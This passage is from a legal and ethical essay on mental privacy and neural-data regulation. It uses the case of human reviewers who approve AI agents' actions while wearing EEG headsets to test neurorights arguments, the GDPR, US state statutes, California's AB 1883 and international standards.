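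Ordinary behaviour can be at least as revealing as neural data. Horiuchi cites one study in which researchers predicted changes in the severity of people's depression from data their phones collected in the background. In another, language models estimated people's personality traits from old Facebook posts, and the estimates correlated modestly with the people's own answers (0.29 on average). Bublitz writes that presumably not much makes neural data special compared with search histories, movement logs or banking records. An employer would probably learn more about a reviewer's doubts from reading her chat messages than from any current headset.

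Ienca and Andorno accept that interrogation and the polygraph threatened mental privacy long before brain scanners existed. They reply that these methods work through proxies, such as speech and pulse, and are not very accurate. This reply depends on neurotechnology being better, but an EEG headset in an office may not be. Farahany gave a stronger answer to the journal that published *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights*, saying that biometric data "deserves a higher level of protection" whenever someone uses it to infer a mental state. With this answer, she gives up the idea that the brain needs its own category and moves towards a source-neutral rule, which would cover inferences about the mind from any data.

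Another reply is that the employer has a reason to look only at what a reviewer hands over as work. The company pays for her approvals, and it would be strange if nobody could examine them, but a doubt that she considered and then dropped was never handed over. This distinction would also protect some behavioural data, such as her eye movements while she was deciding.

The link between mental privacy and autonomy is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Sosa Navarro (2026), in *Workplace Neurosurveillance*, draws on Farahany's idea of a "rumination phase", in which a person is still turning a thought over and needs to be certain that it is private. Workers who expect scrutiny may start to censor themselves even if nobody threatens them. A critic could answer that people think for themselves in front of friends who read their faces well, although friends, unlike employers, cannot cut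 their pay. Sosa Navarro's evidence for the effect on workers comes from a review of electronic monitoring in general, and people who oversee AI might get used to a headset.

Ienca and Andorno see good initial reasons to allow a compulsory brain scan under a court warrant when there are reasonable grounds to suspect someone of a serious crime, although they worry about forced self-incrimination. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe, whom they quote, is stricter and wants to treat the skull as "a domain of absolute privacy" that not even a court order could open. If a warrant could justify a scan, it is hard to maintain that no safety reason could ever justify a headset, but an employer that requires one has no judge to check its reasons.

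### Whether existing rights already do the work

Bublitz mainly objects to the demand for new human rights, specifically the Neurorights Initiative's campaign for five: rights to personal identity, free will, mental privacy, equal access to mental augmentation and protection from algorithmic bias. He worries about rights inflation, in which people label every important interest a human right until the label loses its force. He also objects to neuroexceptionalism, the assumption that anything involving the brain is fundamentally different from everything else.

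Bublitz judges the proposals by criteria from the international lawyer Philip Alston. A new human right should reflect a fundamentally important value, add something to existing law, be able to win very wide international agreement and be precise enough to create identifiable duties. Bublitz finds "free will" and "personal identity" too vague. He considers mental privacy precise enough but redundant, because the general right to privacy already implies it. He points to the 1890 article that launched the modern right to privacy, in which Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis wrote that people may ordinarily decide how far to communicate their "thoughts, sentiments, and emotions".

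New rights also restrict what a democratic majority can decide. Bublitz warns that a strong right to mental privacy could obstruct criminal investigations, while strict rules on neural data could hold back useful research.

Ienca and Andorno believe their proposals pass tests of this kind. They argue that privacy law was designed for information that exists outside the person it describes, but that brain information is hard to separate from the brain activity that produces it, so the law should protect both. This argument for a new right seems unconvincing. A blood sample also comes from the body and reveals things its owner does not control, and Ienca and Andorno themselves accept that people can reasonably expect privacy for information from blood or saliva.

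A better reply is that the general right leaves too much undecided. A reviewer who objected to a headset would have to wait for a court to work out what "privacy" requires, and she might lose her job in the meantime. Bublitz accepts that separating a specific right from a general one can sometimes be useful, and says that the interesting questions concern the scope, strength and limits of mental privacy. But an ordinary statute could settle many of those questions. If the EU's data-protection rules turn out to miss some neural data, Bublitz himself suggests adding it to their existing list of sensitive data.

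Experts disagree about whether protecting mental privacy requires new rights. The Neurorights Foundation examined seven human-rights treaties and found that they did not protect brain data sufficiently, while the human-rights lawyer Susie Alegre told the same journal as Farahany that adding or amending rights makes no sense. Ienca now says he is agnostic about whether to create new rights or reinterpret old ones. The twenty reviewers may not need a new right, because if Bublitz is right that mental privacy is already part of the right to privacy, current law requires their employer to have a good reason for the headsets.

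### The duty to pay attention and the duty to dissent

Overseers have a weaker claim than most employees to keep their alertness private, because their job is to notice things and somebody else may suffer if they don't. Sosa Navarro accepts that an employer may sometimes interfere with privacy to prevent serious harm, and gives drowsiness detection for drivers as an example. A reviewer who approves irreversible deletions is in a somewhat similar position, so her employer may reasonably ask whether she is fit to work.

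That reason justifies collecting only a little information. The employer needs to know whether the reviewer can do the job now, not why she slept badly or what she thinks of the agent. The reason is also weaker if the headset cannot reliably detect whether she can do the job, because an interference with privacy that does not improve safety has little justification.

Overseers also have a special reason to keep unexpressed doubts private, because they have a duty to disagree with the AI when it is wrong. Suppose a reviewer feels some doubt about 30 refunds in a day, checks them all, and stops two. This is good oversight, but a record of the other 28 doubts could make her look indecisive in an annual review. If one of those 28 refunds later turned out to be fraudulent, the record could also look like proof that she had known.

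A reviewer could not avoid a neural record of her doubts by controlling her brain's responses, but she could avoid one by looking less carefully, because an error-related potential depends on perceiving an error. A company that collected evidence of doubt might therefore discourage its reviewers from looking closely enough to have any. No experiment has tested this on overseers, but the incentive is a reason for concern. Jurors announce their verdict in public but deliberate in private, partly for a similar reason, so that they can try out an opinion and abandon it.

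An employer could object that it has a legitimate interest in doubts too, because a reviewer may notice a danger and keep quiet. That does happen, but the employer can usually make it easier to speak up. For example, it could add an "unsure" button that sends the case to a colleague, with no penalty for using it. This would bring out many of the doubts that matter and let the reviewer decide when to express them.

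One EEG recording can contain signs of both drowsiness and doubt. A device that sent the employer only the signs of drowsiness would protect reviewers better than a promise to look only at those signs.

### When the software overrules the reviewer

Suppose a reviewer approves an agent's request to delete 4,000 inactive customer accounts. A fraction of a second later, her headset detects what looks like an error-related potential. The software cancels the deletion and records that she rejected it. She says she meant to approve it.

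The argument for the software is serious. People press buttons out of habit, and the reviewer may have followed the agent's recommendation even though some part of her had noticed a problem. In the drone simulation by Baker and colleagues, votes based on EEG beat votes based on button presses when the AI's cue was wrong. That result has weaknesses, but a brain response might still sometimes contain useful information that the stated decision lacks. If the accounts could not be restored, ignoring that response could seem reckless.

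False alarms are one reason to hesitate. Suppose that reviewers notice an error just after 1% of their approvals, and that the detector catches 80% of those cases but also wrongly flags 20% of the other approvals. Out of 1,000 approvals, the software would flag 206, and only eight of the flags would follow a noticed error. It would treat about 25 intended approvals as mistakes for every real mistake it corrected.

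Even with a better detector, it would be unclear what the response means. She might have disagreed with the deletion, pressed the button sooner than she intended, or been startled by a banner on the screen. Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, discusses a similar problem with software that labels emotions. Some disagreement remains however many people label the same expression, so no amount of labelling recovers a single true meaning. Software can still report high confidence in one label. Inoshita adds the moral premise that nobody should treat a system as the authority on something it cannot recover, and concludes that the person who has the emotion should have the final say over what it means.

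The comparison with oversight is imperfect. Whether the deletion breaks a company rule is often a matter of fact over which the reviewer has no special authority, so she could be wrong and the headset right. But her approval is an act, made with a power the company gave her, and not a hidden state that a device can discover more accurately than she can. Her brain response may be evidence that she decided badly, but it cannot show that she decided something else, so the record that she "rejected" the deletion is false.

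The false record would also make responsibility hard to assign. If cancelling the deletion caused a problem, she would appear responsible. If the software could also release an action she had stopped whenever it detected no sign of doubt in her, she would lose the power to intervene that makes her an overseer.

It is easier to defend a pause, in which the software holds the deletion and asks her to confirm, and her second answer counts. This would catch some slips without replacing her judgement, but a short delay on every irreversible action would do the same without a headset. If the company thinks one person should not be able to delete 4,000 accounts, it can require a second reviewer for large deletions. That rule would depend on the size of the risk and would reveal nothing about anyone's mind.

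Even prompting an overseer to pause can expose her, because if the system logged every prompt, her supervisor could count how often she had seemed to doubt herself. The prompt would intrude much less if she alone could see it and the software kept no record. Using her neural response to train the agent raises a further problem, since it turns a reaction she never chose to express into feedback on the agent's work.

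### What international law adds

Human-rights treaties bind states, so a reviewer cannot normally use one to sue a private company directly. They still matter to her, because states must protect people from private interference as well as refrain from interfering themselves. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy, and Sosa Navarro explains that the UN Human Rights Committee interprets it as covering interference by private parties. Privacy is a qualified right, so the law can permit interference that is necessary and proportionate.

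The European Court of Human Rights has applied this approach to workplaces. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a case about an employer that monitored an employee's messages, the court said the factors national courts should consider include whether the employer gave notice, how intrusive the monitoring was, what justified it, whether a milder method would have worked and how it affected the employee. The company with the locked approval button would probably struggle to show that breaks and a smaller queue would not have worked. In *Surikov v. Ukraine*, the court found a violation where an employer had kept and shared an employee's mental-health data beyond what it needed to decide on a promotion. A headset that picked up signs of ADHD or depression could create a similar problem.

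Some labour standards are more specific but are not binding. A code of practice adopted by experts at the International Labour Organization in 1996 rules out using polygraphs and similar "truth-verification" equipment on workers, and allows continuous monitoring only where health, safety or the protection of property requires it. A headset that checked whether a reviewer really believed in her approval would be a lot like a polygraph, but one that checked whether she was awake might fit the safety exception.

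The right to freedom of thought in Article 18 of the Covenant offers stronger protection because, on the dominant view, it is absolute, so no safety reason can justify violating it. But there is no settled definition of a thought. Ligthart and colleagues contrast broad readings, which cover thoughts on all matters, with narrower ones, which cover only political and social thought or views that shape a person's way of life. They suggest that the importance of a mental state could help decide when absolute protection applies, since a political conviction matters more than a choice of socks.

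Sosa Navarro argues that technology which decodes attention, emotion or fatigue may indirectly force workers to disclose their mental states, contrary to freedom of thought. This seems too broad in the case of fatigue. If drowsiness counted as a thought, even a lorry driver's alertness monitor could be unlawful, however many lives it saved. A reviewer's moral objection to what an AI agent is doing has a much stronger claim to absolute protection, and an ordinary doubt about a refund probably falls somewhere between the two. Ligthart and colleagues caution against assuming that the absolute right to freedom of thought covers mental privacy.

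In 2021, Chile became the first country to amend its constitution to protect brain activity. The amendment requires lawmakers to regulate how people use science and technology on human beings, and especially to safeguard brain activity and the information that comes from it. The protection therefore depends partly on later legislation. *Neurorights in the Constitution* reports that the reforms have been criticized as "vague and premature".

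The Chilean Supreme Court applied the amended constitution in *Girardi v. Emotiv* in August 2023. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the reform, bought an EEG headset from the American company Emotiv and complained about how it stored and used his brain data. The court found that Emotiv had violated the constitution's guarantees of physical and psychological integrity and of privacy. It ordered the company to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. Because the constitution already protected privacy before the reform, the case only partly supports the claim that new rights are necessary. The ruling also does not settle what an employer may ask of a reviewer, since Girardi was a customer who could stop using the product without risking his wages.

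UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025, directly addresses work. It is not legally binding but may still influence later law. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* notes that UNESCO's earlier recommendation on AI partly inspired the EU's AI Act. Horiuchi explains that the neurotechnology Recommendation's ethical principles also cover non-neural data from which mental states can be inferred, so they would apply to eye tracking and heart rate used for that purpose.

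According to a guide from three of UNESCO's national commissions, the Recommendation asks states to ensure that:

- employers consult workers and their representatives before they introduce neurotechnology, and decide on it jointly with them;
- each worker actively opts in, after free and informed consent, and can opt out at any time;
- employers do not use neural data, or other data that reveals mental states, for purposes the workers have not agreed to, or outside the workplace and working hours;
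- employers do not share such data outside the business without the worker's explicit approval and a legal basis.

Under these provisions, the company could not impose the headsets on its twenty reviewers, even for safety. The guide recognises that fatigue monitoring could make driving and machine work safer, but says that every use must be strictly voluntary. These positions are hard to combine because the people most likely to fail a fatigue check may be the ones who decline it. An employer that followed the Recommendation and still wanted to check every reviewer would have to offer an alternative without neurotechnology, such as a short reaction-time test before the shift. What makes a reviewer's consent valid is a further problem.

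## What counts as neural data and whose data the statutes protect

UNESCO's Recommendation deals directly with workers but is not binding. Several American states have binding statutes on neural data, but legislators wrote nearly all of them to protect customers. A company in Colorado or Connecticut that put EEG headsets on its twenty reviewers would owe them very little under those statutes, because an employee at work does not count as a "consumer". California is the main exception. Even there, an employer that estimated attention from gaze or typing instead of EEG would probably not be collecting neural data.

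### Five definitions of neural data

Colorado, California, Montana, Connecticut and Vermont have passed laws since 2024 that single out neural data. Vermont was the fifth, according to the law firm Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026). Montana amended a genetic-privacy law, while the other four states list neural data as "sensitive" personal data in a general consumer-privacy law.

The definitions differ first in how much of the nervous system they cover. The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord. The peripheral nervous system is the nerves that connect them to the rest of the body, including the heart, the eyes and the hands.

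| State | Nervous system | Limit on the definition | Main duty | Enforcement | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Central and peripheral | Only data used, or meant to be used, for identification | Obtain consent | Attorney general and district attorneys | 7 August 2024 |
| California | Central and peripheral | Excludes anything inferred from non-neural information | Let people see, correct and delete the data and limit its use | State privacy agency and attorney general | 1 January 2025 |
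| Montana | Central and peripheral | Excludes "downstream physical effects" of neural activity | Give notice and obtain express consent | Attorney general | 1 October 2025 |
| Connecticut | Central only | None stated | Obtain consent | Attorney general | 1 July 2026 |
| Vermont | Central only | None stated | Obtain consent, and process only what the purpose reasonably requires | Attorney general | 1 January 2028 |

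Colorado's law may cover very little neural data, although it looks broad. It protects neural data as a type of "biological data", a term that includes only data someone uses, or intends to use, for identification. In *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, an analysis for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, Victory (2025) doubts that the law covers many consumer products, because companies do not currently use neural data to identify people. Researchers have identified volunteers from their brain responses, but Colorado's definition depends on how the company uses or intends to use the data. The reviewers' employer would know from the login who was wearing each headset and would not need neural data to identify them, so the law might not protect that data.

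California's law has a different weakness. Its stricter rules for sensitive data apply only when a business uses the data to infer characteristics about a person. An attention score is an inference, but an employer could argue that a one-minute lapse is not a "characteristic". That argument would be harder to make if the employer averaged the scores over a year and called the reviewer inattentive.

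In Montana, it is unclear which organisations have to comply. Victory points out that the genetic-privacy law defines an "entity" as an organisation that sells genetic tests to consumers or that collects, uses or analyses genetic data. Legislators added neurotechnology data to the law but seem to have left this definition unchanged, perhaps by accident. Read literally, the law places no duties on the reviewers' employer or on a headset company that never handles DNA.

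Connecticut and Vermont have the shortest definitions. The Vermont General Assembly's *Vermont Data Privacy and Online Surveillance Act* (2026) covers any information "generated by measuring the activity of an individual's central nervous system". This definition doesn't depend on identification or exclude inferences, so the act would protect EEG better than Colorado's law does, at least for the people it covers.

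### Why a reviewer is usually not a consumer

Vermont's act gives rights to consumers, whom it defines to exclude anyone "acting in a commercial or employment context". It also exempts data about employees that an organisation collects and uses in connection with their jobs. Colorado's and Connecticut's laws exclude employees in much the same way.

Suppose one of the reviewers lives in Vermont and meditates at home with an EEG headband. From 2028, if the headband's maker handles enough Vermonters' data to fall under the act, it will need her consent to process her neural data and will have to delete the data if she asks. Her employer will owe her neither duty, even though a headset records her brain activity throughout an eight-hour workday.

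Some exclusion of employee data makes sense, because employees should not be able to delete records their employer has to keep, such as payroll. But few employers have to keep brain recordings, so this is a poor reason to exclude them. The exemption might stop applying if the employer used the recordings for something unrelated to an employee's job, such as training a product it sells. She would still have to show that she was a consumer, which would be difficult if all her dealings with the company came through her work.

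Another Vermont law does cover her. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) recognises that "each individual" has a right to mental and neural data privacy, with no exception for employees. But it contains no definitions, duties for employers or penalties. Cooley explains that legislators removed the bill's enforceable rules before it passed. The law now mainly instructs the state's AI advisory council to recommend protections by January 2027.

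The California Consumer Privacy Act covers employees because it defines a consumer as a resident of the state, and a temporary exemption for most employee data expired at the start of 2023. If a reviewer's employer is large enough to fall under the act, it must notify her that it is collecting her neural data, and she can ask to see, correct or delete the data. She can also ask the employer to limit how it uses the data, subject to exceptions. These rights mostly help her after the recording has begun, since the act does not generally require an employer to ask permission first. AB 1883, the newer law on workplace surveillance, goes further.

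Colorado's general privacy law excludes employees, but a separate rule on their biometric identifiers took effect in July 2025 under HB 24-1130. An employer can make consent to biometric collection a condition of the job only for a few purposes, such as controlling access to secure areas, recording working hours and protecting workplace safety. The rule also lets employers collect biometric identifiers in ways an employee would reasonably expect from the role.

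It is unclear whether Colorado's employee rule covers EEG. A biometric identifier is data that can be processed to identify someone uniquely, whether or not the employer intends to do so. The experiment in which a computer identified volunteers from their brain responses to acronyms suggests that some recordings might qualify, but a reviewer's EEG during ordinary work might be much less distinctive. An attention score, such as 62 out of 100, does not identify anyone, so the rule might protect the raw recording but not the score that the employer uses.

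Montana's genetic-privacy law appears to treat any resident as a consumer, without an exception for employees. The law probably does not help the reviewers, though, because its definition of an "entity" does not seem to cover their employer.

### Delaware and the unfinished bills

Delaware's HB 380, signed on 2 September 2026 and effective from 1 January 2027, adds neural data to the state's list of sensitive data, which requires opt-in consent. It also covers inferences drawn from other data when someone uses them "to reveal or identify" a sensitive category, according to the Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026). A company that inferred a customer's depression from purchases could therefore be handling sensitive data without having measured anything about the customer's body.

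The definition of a consumer still leaves out employees, but one new set of duties protects them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* explains that these duties apply when an organisation gives a third party a "report", such as a score or recommendation, about any Delaware resident for use in a significant decision, such as one about an employment opportunity. The organisation must contractually require the recipient to tell the person about any adverse action based on the report and, with some exceptions, to offer human review. The person can also ask the organisation for the underlying data and correct it.

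Whether these duties would help a reviewer depends on how her employer set up the headsets. If the employer calculated the scores itself and used them to dismiss her, no third party would have received a report. If a vendor ran the headsets only on the employer's instructions, the employer would probably not count as a third party either, because the pre-amendment definition in the Delaware Code's *Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* excludes the organisation that controls the data. The duties would be more likely to apply if the vendor built its own profiles of workers and sold them to employers. They could also apply if her old employer sent her attention record to a new one.

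Congress has not passed a statute of this kind. The U.S. Senate's *Management of Individuals’ Neural Data Act of 2025* (2025), known as the MIND Act, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study neural data and report within a year. The study would have to cover hiring, surveillance and performance evaluation at work, as well as uses that the law should prohibit even when a person consents. The bill would eventually restrict federal agencies' use of neurotechnology but would impose no duties on private employers. Three Democratic senators introduced it in September 2025, and PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025* (2025), a legislative tracker, lists it as still in committee. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

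State legislators introduced nine bills on neural data in the first six weeks of 2026, according to Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026). Illinois SB 2994 is the most relevant to the reviewers. As introduced, it would bar employers from requesting or buying neural data about employees, making neurotechnology a condition of employment, or basing employment decisions on the data. An employee could sue for at least $2,500 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional or reckless one. But the bill copies Montana's exclusion of pupil dilation, movement and breathing rate, so an employer could still record these with a camera. A second Illinois bill, HB 5179, would have required consent to store or transfer neural data, but it failed in March, according to LegiList's *HB 5179* (2026).

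The other proposals would do less for employees. New York's bill covers data brokers, and Virginia's would add neural data to a consumer law that excludes people acting in an employment context. Alabama's HB 263 defines a consumer as any resident, which seems to include a reviewer. But it limits companies to uses that an average customer would reasonably expect from the product, and it is unclear how that limit applies to someone whose employer gave her the headset.

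### Sorting the reviewer's signals

The table below shows only whether each kind of data fits the definition, not who counts as a consumer. It omits Colorado because every row would have the same entry, that the data must be for identification. The last column covers the GDPR, the European Union's general data-protection law, which gives extra protection to "special categories" of data.

| Data about the reviewer | California | Montana | Connecticut and Vermont | Special category under the GDPR |
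|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw EEG | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Attention score calculated from EEG | Probably | Probably | Probably | Uncertain |
| Muscle signals from electrodes on the skin | Probably | Uncertain | No | Uncertain |
| Heart-rate variability from a wristband | Probably not | Probably not | No | Uncertain |
| Pupil size | Probably not | No | No | Only if it reveals health |
| Gaze | Probably not | Probably not | No | Only if it reveals health |
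| Keystrokes | Probably not | Probably not | No | Only if they reveal health or serve to identify her |

An attention score calculated from EEG is probably neural data because it results from measuring the brain, even though software processes the measurements first. An employer could argue that only the voltages come from "measuring" and that the score is an inference. This argument seems weak, since it would let the employer escape the rules by deleting the recording and keeping the score it uses to judge the worker. California excludes only inferences from *non-neural* information. A score that combines EEG with gaze and typing is a harder case because it is partly inferred from non-neural information.

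Muscle signals are hard to classify because the nerves that make a muscle contract belong to the peripheral nervous system. California's definition probably covers a sensor that records the resulting electrical activity. Montana covers measurements of peripheral nerves but excludes "motor activity", and a muscle sensor could fit either description. Connecticut's and Vermont's definitions would not cover a muscle sensor on the forearm. An EEG headset also picks up signals from the jaw muscles, but an employer could hardly claim that those signals were unprotected, since it could not easily separate them from the brain signals. Victory doubts more generally that anyone can fully separate central from peripheral data, because the two systems are so closely connected.

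The more natural reading is that a wristband measures the pulse and that any conclusion about the nervous system is an inference from it. But because nerves help regulate the heartbeat, one could also say that the band measures them indirectly, and Victory warns that some definitions might technically cover a smartwatch. The MIND Act takes the first approach. It puts heart-rate variability and eye tracking in a separate group called "other related data", which does not directly measure the nervous system but can reveal mental states. The bill does not govern how California courts read their state's law, but it shows that some legislators consider the two kinds of data different.

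Montana explicitly excludes pupil dilation. Its exclusion of motor activity probably also covers gaze and typing, since both are movements. California doesn't list such exclusions, and Victory uses typing to show how far a literal reading of its statute could go. The brain controls the fingers through the nerves, so a record of keystrokes is, in a sense, a record of nervous-system activity. A court would probably reject that reading because it would make every email sensitive neural data.

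### EEG and the GDPR

The GDPR has no exception for employees. It protects any living person an organisation can identify, so all the data in the table would be personal data if the employer could link it to a particular reviewer. It is less clear when the data would count as special category data, which an employer may process only if one of a limited set of exceptions applies.

The special categories of data in Article 9 of the GDPR include data about health, political opinions and religious beliefs, as well as biometric data used to identify someone. Neural data is not listed, so EEG data has to qualify under one of the listed categories, most likely health. The GDPR defines health data as personal data related to physical or mental health that reveals information about a person's health status. Its preamble gives information about a person's "physiological or biomedical state" as an example,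 whatever the source.

EEG arguably falls under Article 9 because a recording made to detect drowsiness may also contain signs of epilepsy or the effects of medication. Horiuchi notes that the article can cover data that would reveal a listed category only indirectly, and the EU's Court of Justice has read the article broadly. An employer that stored eight hours of raw EEG from each reviewer every day would therefore be unwise to assume that it held no health data.

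The argument against treating office EEG as health data is that a recording has to reveal something about health, and most of these recordings might not. The software that Lu and colleagues tested gave inconsistent results for ADHD and depression. If a remote possibility of diagnosis were enough, recordings of a person's voice or typing might also count as health data. This is a reasonable objection to treating every EEG signal as health data automatically, but it is less persuasive for stored recordings, because better software could reveal more from them later.

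The attention score is uncertain for a different reason. Calling a reviewer "attentive" seems to describe what she is doing, while calling her "unfit for duty because of fatigue" comes close to a statement about her health. Two employers could run the same calculation and end up in different categories because they named or used the result differently. Deleting the signal within seconds would reduce the risk but wouldn't settle the legal question, because the device would still process EEG briefly.

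One advantage of this uncertainty is that the GDPR can give extra protection to a finding of depression whether it came from a headset or from chat messages, because the law looks mainly at what the information reveals. But it has no general category for inferences about the mind. Adding neural data to the GDPR's list, as Bublitz suggests, would remove the doubt about EEG but would not cover a score based on typing.

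### The case for a neural-only rule, and how to avoid it

Rules that cover only neural data are fairly easy to apply. A regulator can check whether a product has sensors that measure the nervous system and doesn't have to decide what counts as a mental state. Horiuchi, who argues for a broader rule, accepts that the narrower one gives companies and regulators clarity.

Laws with narrower definitions are also easier to pass. The Neurorights Foundation's *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*, a briefing by the group that worked on the laws in California, Colorado and Montana, advises legislators not to include inferences from other body sensors. It reports that all four states with neural-data laws at the time had considered and rejected the broader approach, and that companies with an interest in each type of sensor data are ready to oppose new rules. The American Medical Association's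 policy-making body also opposed the broader definition in June 2025, arguing that such data is a distinct category with its own regulatory needs.

A narrow law that passes can protect more people than a broad one that fails, so the political advice may well be right. But it does not show that the line between neural and non-neural data is in the right place. The Neurorights Foundation also claims that non-neural sensor data is "much less sensitive", but how sensitive data is depends on what someone does with it. Phone data that predicts changes in a person's depression is surely more sensitive than a minute of noisy EEG.

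The twenty reviewers' employer could easily avoid a rule that covers only neural data by replacing the headsets with webcams and software that monitors typing. It could still produce 480 attention scores per shift, and these might be no worse than the old ones, since a camera can directly record whether someone's eyes are closed. The reviewers' privacy would not improve, because their supervisor would still receive a minute-by-minute judgement about their minds.

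In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, the legal scholar Solove (2026) argues that state-law definitions limited to the central nervous system are too narrow. He adds that even a wider definition of neural data would not protect the privacy of the mind, because companies can learn so much about mental activity from other data. He concludes that there needs to be a radical rethinking of how the law regulates the collection and processing of personal data.

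The second criticism matters much more for the reviewers. Adding the peripheral nervous system to Vermont's definition would cover a muscle sensor and perhaps, on a generous reading, a wristband, but not software that counts pauses in typing. Neither change would help a reviewer in Vermont unless the law treated her as a consumer.

### Horiuchi's source-neutral test

Horiuchi proposes a three-part test for when a source-neutral rule should apply, and all three parts must be met. First, software or another technical process must produce or help shape an output, such as a score, label or alert. Second, someone must present or treat that output as evidence about how a person thinks, feels, attends, intends or decides. Third, it must be possible to link the output to an identifiable person.

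Horiuchi compares two cases in which an employer receives a score describing a job applicant as emotionally unstable. The score comes from neural signals recorded by a wearable device in the first case, and from the applicant's writing and old online posts in the second. Everything else is the same, including the score's format and range of accuracy, the hiring decision and how long the employer keeps the result. A law limited to neural data would cover only the first case. The applicant could lose the job for the same reason in both, so it is hard to justify protecting them in only one.

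The test excludes raw bodily measurements, such as a wristband's reading of 72 beats a minute. It covers the same wristband once software uses the heart rate to infer anxiety or low attention. The name of the output does not matter, so an employer could not avoid the test by calling an attention score an "engagement index" if supervisors used it to decide who was concentrating.

Horiuchi would then set the employer's duties according to what could go wrong. Continuous monitoring would require at least the middle of three levels of protection. Using the score in a major employment decision would require the highest, which includes testing the system for that use, independent review and a way for the worker to challenge the result. Where feasible, the employer would also have to offer an equivalent alternative that did not involve inferences about the worker's mind.

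A few uses would be prohibited unless a legal authority approved a narrow exception. One is secretly inferring that a reviewer is depressed and using that to dismiss her. Secretly inferring that she is drowsy would not automatically be prohibited, because the rule is stricter for attributes such as mental health, religion and political commitment.

This scheme would still give neural data some special treatment, since using an implant would bring duties that using software to read emails would not. But using an ordinary headset in hiring would bring the same duties as using the text-based system. That seems right for the reviewers, whose main concern is what their supervisor learns and does with the information. Horiuchi acknowledges that the levels and thresholds are provisional and untested in practice.

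### Would a broad rule cover ordinary observation?

People at work constantly infer one another's mental states. If a supervisor sees a reviewer yawn, concludes that she is tired and offers her a coffee, it would be absurd to require a validation study first. Captain Compliance's *Delaware HB 380* reports a similar complaint about software from industry groups, which consider Delaware's wording on inferences unusually broad and fear that it could cover routine analytics and online shopping data.

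Horiuchi's test doesn't cover the supervisor, because it excludes human interpretation without technical help. It also excludes ordinary predictions that aren't about a person's mind. The difficult cases involve everyday management software. Suppose the approval log shows that a reviewer approved 40 refunds in two minutes without opening any of them. The log records what she did, so the test doesn't cover it. The test does apply if a dashboard marks the entry "inattentive", and it probably still applies if the dashboard marks it only "fast approvals" but managers treat that label as proof that she was not concentrating.

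This would burden employers, who have good reasons to look for rushed approvals, and the highest level of duties would be expensive for a small company. But an employer could usually avoid the burden by relying on what reviewers do. If a reviewer approves 40 refunds without opening them, the employer has a fair reason to speak to her and doesn't need a theory about her mental state. A rule that pushed employers to rely on conduct would probably improve their decisions.

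Another worry is that a legal category for inferences about the mind could make weak science look respectable. A manager might assume that a regulated attention score must be sound. Horiuchi replies that an inference can be covered by the rule without being valid, and that poor evidence may be a reason to forbid its use. This reply depends on regulators being able to recognise poor evidence. If they only checked that the employer had completed the right forms, the worry would be justified.

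The law could instead ignore data and inferences and regulate only what employers do, for example by banning discipline based on attention scores. Horiuchi considers this the most serious alternative and would prefer it wherever legislators can define the harmful act directly. It is simpler, and it avoids arguments about whether a pupil is part of the nervous system. But it would not stop an employer from recording a reviewer for a year before deciding what to do with the recordings. A source-neutral rule could limit that collection if legislators put it in employment law or another statute that covers people at work.

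## Monitoring that employers may not carry out

California's AB 1883, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to collect neural data or infer employees' emotions. Once it takes effect on 1 January 2027, the company with the twenty reviewers probably could not use its EEG headsets in California, although a badly worded safety clause makes this open to dispute. The EU bans employers from inferring emotions but not fatigue. In every US state, older federal laws on lie detectors and medical examinations would restrict some uses of a headset.

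Summaries of AB 1883 are often wrong because legislators changed the bill so much. California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) reports that employees can sue under it, but senators had deleted that right three weeks earlier. The summary at the top of GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) makes the same mistake and also says the bill bans inferring religious beliefs or disability. The chaptered text further down the same page, which is the version that became law, contains neither the right to sue nor that ban.

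### What AB 1883 prohibits

AB 1883 adds sections 1580 to 1583 to California's Labor Code. Section 1580 defines the terms. Section 1581 contains the ban, which applies when all of these conditions are true:

- An employer uses a workplace surveillance tool, which means almost any device or software that collects data about employees, as opposed to a person watching them directly.
- The tool uses AI, meaning a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs.
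- The employer uses the tool on employees.
- The employer uses it either to collect neural data or to recognise, infer or predict someone's emotional state.

The reviewers' headsets meet all four conditions. They measure brain activity, so their recordings are neural data under a definition that closely follows the one in California's consumer privacy law. The software uses patterns from calibration to generate a score, so it uses AI. The score would be unlawful even if it were accurate. The reviewers' agreement would not make it lawful, because the act has no exception for consent.

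The definition of an employer includes businesses of any size, state and local government, staffing agencies, and the companies that hire workers through them. California's consumer privacy law, by contrast, applies only to larger businesses and does not cover public employers.

The ban's rule on neural data does not cover anything inferred from non-neural information, but its rule on emotions applies whatever the source. If software labelled a reviewer "frustrated", the ban would apply whether the label came from a webcam, a wristband or her chat messages. If a webcam system labelled her "inattentive", the ban probably would not apply, because people don't usually think of attention as an emotion. Employers who replaced the headsets with webcams could therefore probably still monitor attention without breaching the ban.

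The act does not define "emotional state". Early drafts of the bill, collected in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), defined emotion recognition technology as AI that infers a worker's "internal emotional and behavioral state" from signs such as facial expression and heart rate. Under that definition, attention might have counted as a behavioural state. Stress is a difficult case under the final wording, since many people would call it an emotion but a vendor could present it as a measure of physical strain.

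Another late change made the bill's ban depend on what the employer uses an AI tool for. Until 21 August, the bill would have barred tools that were merely capable of inferring emotion or collecting neural data. Under the final version, a company whose camera system includes an emotion feature that nobody has switched on is probably not breaking the law.

### Does the safety clause permit a vigilance headset?

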